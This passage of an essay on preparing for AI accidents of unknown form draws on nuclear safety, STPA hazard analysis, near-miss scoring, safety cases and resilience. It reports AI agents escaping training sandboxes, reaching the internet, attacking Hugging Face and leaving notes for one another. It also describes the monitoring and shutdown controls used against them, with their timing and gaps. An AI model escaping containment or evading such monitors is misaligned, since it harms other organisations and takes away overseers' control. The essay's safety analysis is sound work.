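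California's lawsuit against OpenAI could lead to a binding judgment, but courts usually take years. None of the new bills appears to have become law by early December, nearly five months after the attack on Hugging Face became public, and the Congress elected in November doesn't meet until January 2027. Congress passed a law less than three months after the thalidomide story, but by then thousands of children had been injured and a bill was already well advanced. No one is known to have died in the AI incidents, so we can't tell from them what Congress would do after a blackout that killed hundreds of people.

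The strongest government action of the year came before the Hugging Face attack. In June, three days after Anthropic released its new model, Fable 5, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it because tests had shown alarming abilities in cyberattacks. Gilman writes that the government lifted the restrictions a couple of weeks later. The order shows that a government can act before something terrible happens, but such a short suspension is weak evidence that governments will sustain such action.

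There is even less sign that the incidents have destroyed trust. Anthropic listed "existential risks to humanity" as a risk factor in its IPO prospectus, as Tom's Hardware reports, and investors still bought the shares. But investors aren't the public, and they may have expected the company to profit whether or not people trusted it.

### Relying on a warning shot

A warning shot is a harmful but survivable event that is expected to make people take a larger risk seriously. The executive in Russell's story hopes for one, but nobody can choose the order of disasters, and the first large one may be too severe to recover from.

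Even a survivable disaster helps only if governments respond well. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the first disaster is survivable, and then a 50% chance that governments do enough to prevent a worse one. (Both numbers are invented.) The chance that waiting works is

0.8 × 0.5 = 40%.

If the first disaster were certain to be survivable, the chance would rise only to 50%. On these figures, the risk of a poor response lowers the chance more than the risk of an unsurvivable first disaster, although an unsurvivable disaster would be worse because nobody would get another attempt. A strong response can also target a different danger, as the 1962 drug law mostly did.

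The executive may be right that a limited disaster followed by regulation is better than no regulation and a later catastrophe. But this comparison leaves out a third possibility, that governments act without a disaster, as the Commerce Department briefly did. People who think this is impossible have less reason to work for it.

Gilman accuses the industry's leaders of having "quietly made peace" with needing a disaster. His evidence is mostly one anonymous executive's remark, and other insiders are plainly unwilling to wait for one. Many of them supported an open letter asking the United States to lead in creating an international regulator, Common Dreams reports. Russell himself has said that letting companies play Russian roulette with everybody's lives is "a total dereliction of duty" by governments, according to Fortune (2026).

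Russell wants developers to prove that a system is safe before they release it, as aircraft manufacturers have to. Aviation regulators wrote many of their rules after crashes, so the example partly supports those who expect to learn from disasters. But no air crash has threatened more than a tiny fraction of humanity, so people have always been able to investigate afterward.

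## How to prepare without knowing the form of the accident

Nobody had prepared the operators at Three Mile Island for the accident there in 1979, and about half of the reactor's core melted. But according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the containment building, a sealed shell of steel and concrete around the reactor, held almost all of the radioactive material. The roughly two million people living around the plant received an average dose of about 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray.

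Engineers designed the containment building at Three Mile Island to hold the steam from a rupture of the largest cooling pipe. That pipe never broke, but the building still worked, because radioactive material has to get through the same walls whether it comes from a broken pipe or a stuck valve. Hydrogen also burned inside the building that afternoon, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Three Mile Island Accident*, but it did not breach the walls.

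A defence that blocks a step shared by many accident sequences works largely regardless of the accident's form. No defence blocks every sequence. Two days into the Three Mile Island accident, radioactive gas escaped from an auxiliary building outside the containment, and at Fukushima the containment itself failed. But a broad defence can reduce risk more than a long list of specific ones. Suppose the risk of an accident is 10%, with 6 percentage points from listed forms and 4 from unlisted ones. Eliminating every listed form would leave a 4% risk, while a barrier that stops 80% of accidents, listed or not, would leave 2%.

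For AI agents, the nearest thing to a containment building is a limit on what they can reach, combined with a way to stop them all at once. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. In November 2026 OpenAI also described a system called Control Room, which can halt the models in the company's research experiments within 35 seconds of a command. It acts on the computers that run the models, so researchers don't have to build an off switch into each experiment. It works equally well whether an agent is cheating or has misunderstood its task.

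These defences are less dependable than concrete. On 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its network controls, a model in training found a fault in them and reached the internet. Control Room can't stop a model that somebody has downloaded, and it works only if somebody decides to use it. In June, OpenAI's staff saw an alarm and decided to let the test continue.

### Starting from the loss

A fault tree can miss an accident like the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, in which every part worked. In the early 2000s the engineer Nancy Leveson proposed a different model of accidents, in which safety depends on how people, machines and their surroundings interact, as *From Silos to Systems* (2024) recounts. She and John Thomas then developed a method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, describes its four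 stages:

1. Analysts list the losses that nobody is willing to accept, and the hazards, which are conditions that would lead to a loss in bad enough circumstances.
2. They draw a map of who or what controls each process, and what information comes back to the controller.
3. They take each control action and consider four ways it could be unsafe. Nobody takes the action when it is needed, taking it does harm, it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or it lasts for the wrong length of time.
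4. They work out how each unsafe action could come about.

Suppose that a company lets an AI agent pay its suppliers. A clerk has to approve any payment above £5,000 and can freeze the agent's access to the bank account. The loss is that money goes to somebody the company doesn't owe, and the hazard is that the agent can pay an account nobody has checked. The third stage then looks like this for two of the control actions:

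| How the action is unsafe | The agent pays a supplier | The clerk freezes the agent's payments |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody takes it when it is needed | A supplier goes unpaid and stops deliveries | A fraudster keeps receiving money |
| Taking it does harm | The agent pays a forged invoice | The clerk reacts to a false alarm, and honest suppliers go unpaid |
| It comes at the wrong time | The agent pays before anyone has checked the account | The clerk acts after the money has gone |
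| It lasts for the wrong length of time | The agent keeps paying monthly after the contract ends | The clerk lifts the freeze before finding the cause |

In the fourth stage the analysts might ask why the clerk would fail to freeze payments to a fraudster. Perhaps the clerk hears about payments only from the agent's summaries. Or perhaps the agent splits a £12,000 invoice into three payments of £4,000, so the clerk never receives a request for approval. The company can fix both problems by having the bank send statements directly to the clerk and by applying the approval limit to each supplier's monthly total. These changes help whether the agent has fallen for a criminal's trick, misread an invoice, or learned that small payments go through faster.

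The same questions might have helped at Three Mile Island, where the operators trusted a misleading light, but that is easy to see in hindsight. There is little direct evidence that STPA finds hazards that other methods miss. In a trial at Google, the best example Mylius cites, two engineers worked part-time for five months and found defects in one of the company's services. Google judged that finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. But Google was assessing its own trial, which concerned the reliability of a service, and no second team spent the same amount of time trying a different method.

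Mylius also applied STPA to an imaginary AI agent doing research inside a company. One of the unsafe actions he listed was the agent using file storage to preserve information after its memory had been wiped. The following year, OpenAI's agents left notes for one another in a shared service. This is similar, although Mylius had one agent's memory in mind and the entry was one of many on his list. A company that had taken that entry seriously might at least have checked where its agents could write data.

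STPA quickly becomes laborious. A system with 50 control actions has 200 combinations to consider, even before analysts work out how each could happen. Mylius suggests that language models could do some of this work. The method also relies on the analysts' map of the system, and an agent may find a connection that isn't on it. Even so, STPA is more systematic than what AI companies describe in their published safety frameworks. Mylius found workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts in those frameworks, but no structured way of looking for hazards.

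### Scoring near misses

Since 1979 the American nuclear regulator has scored near misses by how close they came to damaging a reactor core. Its analysts take the failures in a real event as given and calculate the probability that the remaining safeguards would have failed too. The event counts as a precursor if that probability is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand.

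Suppose that a relief valve sticks open, as at Davis-Besse. If the operators had a 10% chance of misreading their instruments, and then a 5% chance of not correcting the mistake in time, the score is

1 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005,

or one in 200. That is a significant precursor even if the operators closed a second valve and nobody was hurt.

Regulators can also add up the scores. If 20 events like this one happen in 1,000 reactor-years, the expected number of damaged cores is 20 × 0.005 = 0.1, or one every 10,000 reactor-years. This estimate is rough, but regulators can make it without waiting for an accident.

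Without a score, people may take a near miss as proof that the system is safe. Hot gas had eroded the seals in the space shuttle's boosters on several flights before it destroyed *Challenger* in 1986. Wasil and colleagues quote the physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the disaster and called the erosion a warning "that something is wrong". He argued that the shuttle's surviving it before didn't guarantee that it would survive again.

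AI developers can't yet calculate such scores, because they don't know the probabilities of the remaining steps. They could still rank incidents by how many safeguards were left. By that measure, the alarm at OpenAI in June 2026 was serious, because the agents had already found one another and little besides staff judgment was left to keep them out of other companies' computers.

Developers do learn from precursors, though less formally. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company let some employees use a model that could work on one task for a long time. The model failed in new ways that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI withdrew it, turned the failures into new tests, and found that models that did better on those tests also behaved more safely in real use. This is fairly good evidence that watching a system at work reveals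 hazards that testing misses, although it comes from the company itself. OpenAI published the account on 20 July, a week after its agents attacked Hugging Face during a different kind of work.

Other organisations can learn from a near miss only if they hear about it. American nuclear plants must notify the regulator of significant events immediately, and at least two of the regulator's inspectors live near each plant. The rules for AI are newer and narrower. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most of the incidents it covers involve a death or an injury. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, but this counts only if it happens outside a test meant to provoke it and shows that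 the risk of catastrophe has materially increased.

In the European Union, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that fall under either law. Both laws define an incident mainly by the damage it does, so a developer probably would not have had to report the June alarm. Under the same rule, a nuclear regulator would not have learned about most stuck valves.

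Public records are a poor source of information about near misses. In the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that the AI Incident Database takes its cases from news reports, and journalists seldom hear about accidents that almost happened.

### Making developers prove safety

If a regulator has to prove that an AI system is dangerous, a developer may release it as long as nobody can describe the accident it would cause. Wasil and colleagues propose that the developer prove safety instead, so not knowing how a system might fail would be a reason not to release it.

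Developers in other industries often do this with a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines one as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer starts with an overall claim, divides it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) adds that the argument should be defensible, which implies that someone can challenge it.

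Wasil and colleagues suggest using evidence from how the model behaves, what happens inside it, and how the developer trained it. For example, a developer could show that its tools can pick out deceptive models from a group of models that all give the same answers. Evidence from behaviour alone would rarely be enough. A developer would need about 300,000 independent rehearsals of the whole release, all without an escape, to show with 95% confidence that the chance of the model escaping human control is less than one in 100,000.

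OpenAI adopted part of this idea after the summer's break-ins. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documents, or safety cases, before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. The guidelines include not rewarding models for cheating, tracking how often models recognise a test, attacking one's own sandboxes to find gaps, and keeping records that agents can't alter, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Several senior managers should review each safety case, and any of them could veto the run, according to the Chinese news site IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*.

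In November OpenAI also gave four outside organisations access to some of its internal resources so they could carry out their own assessments. One of them, Apollo Research, is examining whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company. It has divided the question into four claims:

- Training didn't encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Demanding tests don't provoke them to do so.
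- They haven't tried it during use inside the company.
- If they reasoned about it, somebody could detect the reasoning.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that they have less than the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised. OpenAI can also ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

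All four of Apollo's claims could be true of a model that then wipes a hospital's records by mistake. Apollo didn't set out to rule out such accidents, but a complete safety case would have to, and the developer would have to think of them first. This need to think of accidents in advance is the main weakness of safety cases as a response to unknown forms of accident. Mylius argues that a developer who hasn't searched for hazards systematically can't be highly confident in a safety case. OpenAI calls safety cases a "north star" and concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Its guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, so they don't apply to an agent that a customer is already using.

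A developer can at least decide when to require proof that safeguards are adequate, without specifying a danger. A proposal from OpenAI's leaders, reported on 1 December, would require every laboratory to provide this proof whenever a model is about to pass a set level of ability. They would measure ability partly by how well the model predicts text, known as its perplexity. But OpenAI's chief scientist admits that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss some kinds of improvement. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits.

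### Reducing the damage

Narayanan and Kapoor think people can't learn enough about an AI system's risks before it is in use, so they want governments to concentrate on resilience, the capacity to deal with harm when it comes. They would put the main defences where an attack has to pass through, rather than in the model. For example, a model can't distinguish a user who wants a persuasive email to sell shoes from one who wants it to steal passwords. An email filter can catch the malicious message whether a person or a model wrote it, and whether or not anyone intended the theft.

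A hospital, for example, could choose a service it can't do without, such as patient records, and suppose it has lost that service for some unknown reason. It would work out how long staff could manage on paper, keep a copy of the records off the network, and practise restoring them. If practice cuts the time without records from 14 days to two, the hospital benefits whether the cause is an escaped AI agent, a criminal or a burst pipe.

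Even this plan works only for some forms of accident. If the hospital keeps each copy for only 14 days, it can recover from a sudden loss. But if an agent changes a few prescriptions every day and nobody notices for a month, the hospital will have no correct copy left.

The more serious objection is that people can recover only from limited harm. A hospital can restore its records but not a patient who died while they were missing. If AI systems killed almost everyone, or took control permanently, nobody would be in a position to recover. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that resilience includes making harm less likely as well as less severe. They also call a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI "speculative", meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could settle the question. That is a good reason to do the research, but until the question is settled, plans for recovery can't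 replace efforts to prevent a disaster nobody could recover from.

They also think organisations trust a system with important tasks only after it has proved itself on minor ones, so a dangerously literal-minded system would fail early and its developers would redesign it. The attack on Hugging Face makes this less reassuring, because OpenAI's agents were still in a test when they harmed another company.

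oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, rejects the premise that AI resembles earlier technologies, but thinks that some of Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may be right for other reasons. This supports their claim that people who disagree about AI could still agree on many precautions, including early warning systems, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. They admit that some of their other proposals could backfire. Releasing models openly would give more defenders access to them and reduce society's dependence on one company's model, but it could also make a superintelligent system harder to control. They would go ahead cautiously and be ready to change course.

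### What scenarios are good for

A detailed scenario can be a good test of a response even though it is a poor prediction. On the first morning at Three Mile Island, the authorities began responding without knowing that the core had melted. Two days later, a release of gas caused confusion about whether to evacuate, until the governor advised pregnant women and pre-school children within five miles to leave. A drill about a burst pipe would not have taught anyone about the plant's stuck valve, but it could have shown the governor whom to call and who would decide. After the accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission required better preparation. Plants now test their emergency plans several times a year, and state and local agencies take part in the drills.

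AI companies can test their responses in a similar way. OpenAI replayed its records of the July attack through its new monitoring system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that, in the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. The escape on 20 September was a better test, because OpenAI hadn't designed the system around it. The system flagged that escape within 15 minutes, and a person started to investigate three minutes later.

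An exercise should also measure how long people take to act. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the limits that OpenAI set in August. The monitoring system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff then have to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. Control Room takes another 35 seconds, so the agents should stop after about an hour. That would have been soon enough in July, but the Flash Crash of 2010 was over in less time. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of running the models it covers, and a faster response would probably cost more.

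The best exercises use several scenarios that have little in common. A company could rehearse its response to an agent that escapes from a test, a customer who uses a model to attack a bank, and a medical model that has been giving slightly wrong doses for months. Staff would need different technical skills for each, but in all three somebody has to notice the problem, have the authority to stop the model, and know how to reach the people it is harming. If nobody answers the phone in any of the three, the company has found a fault it can repair without knowing what form an accident will take.
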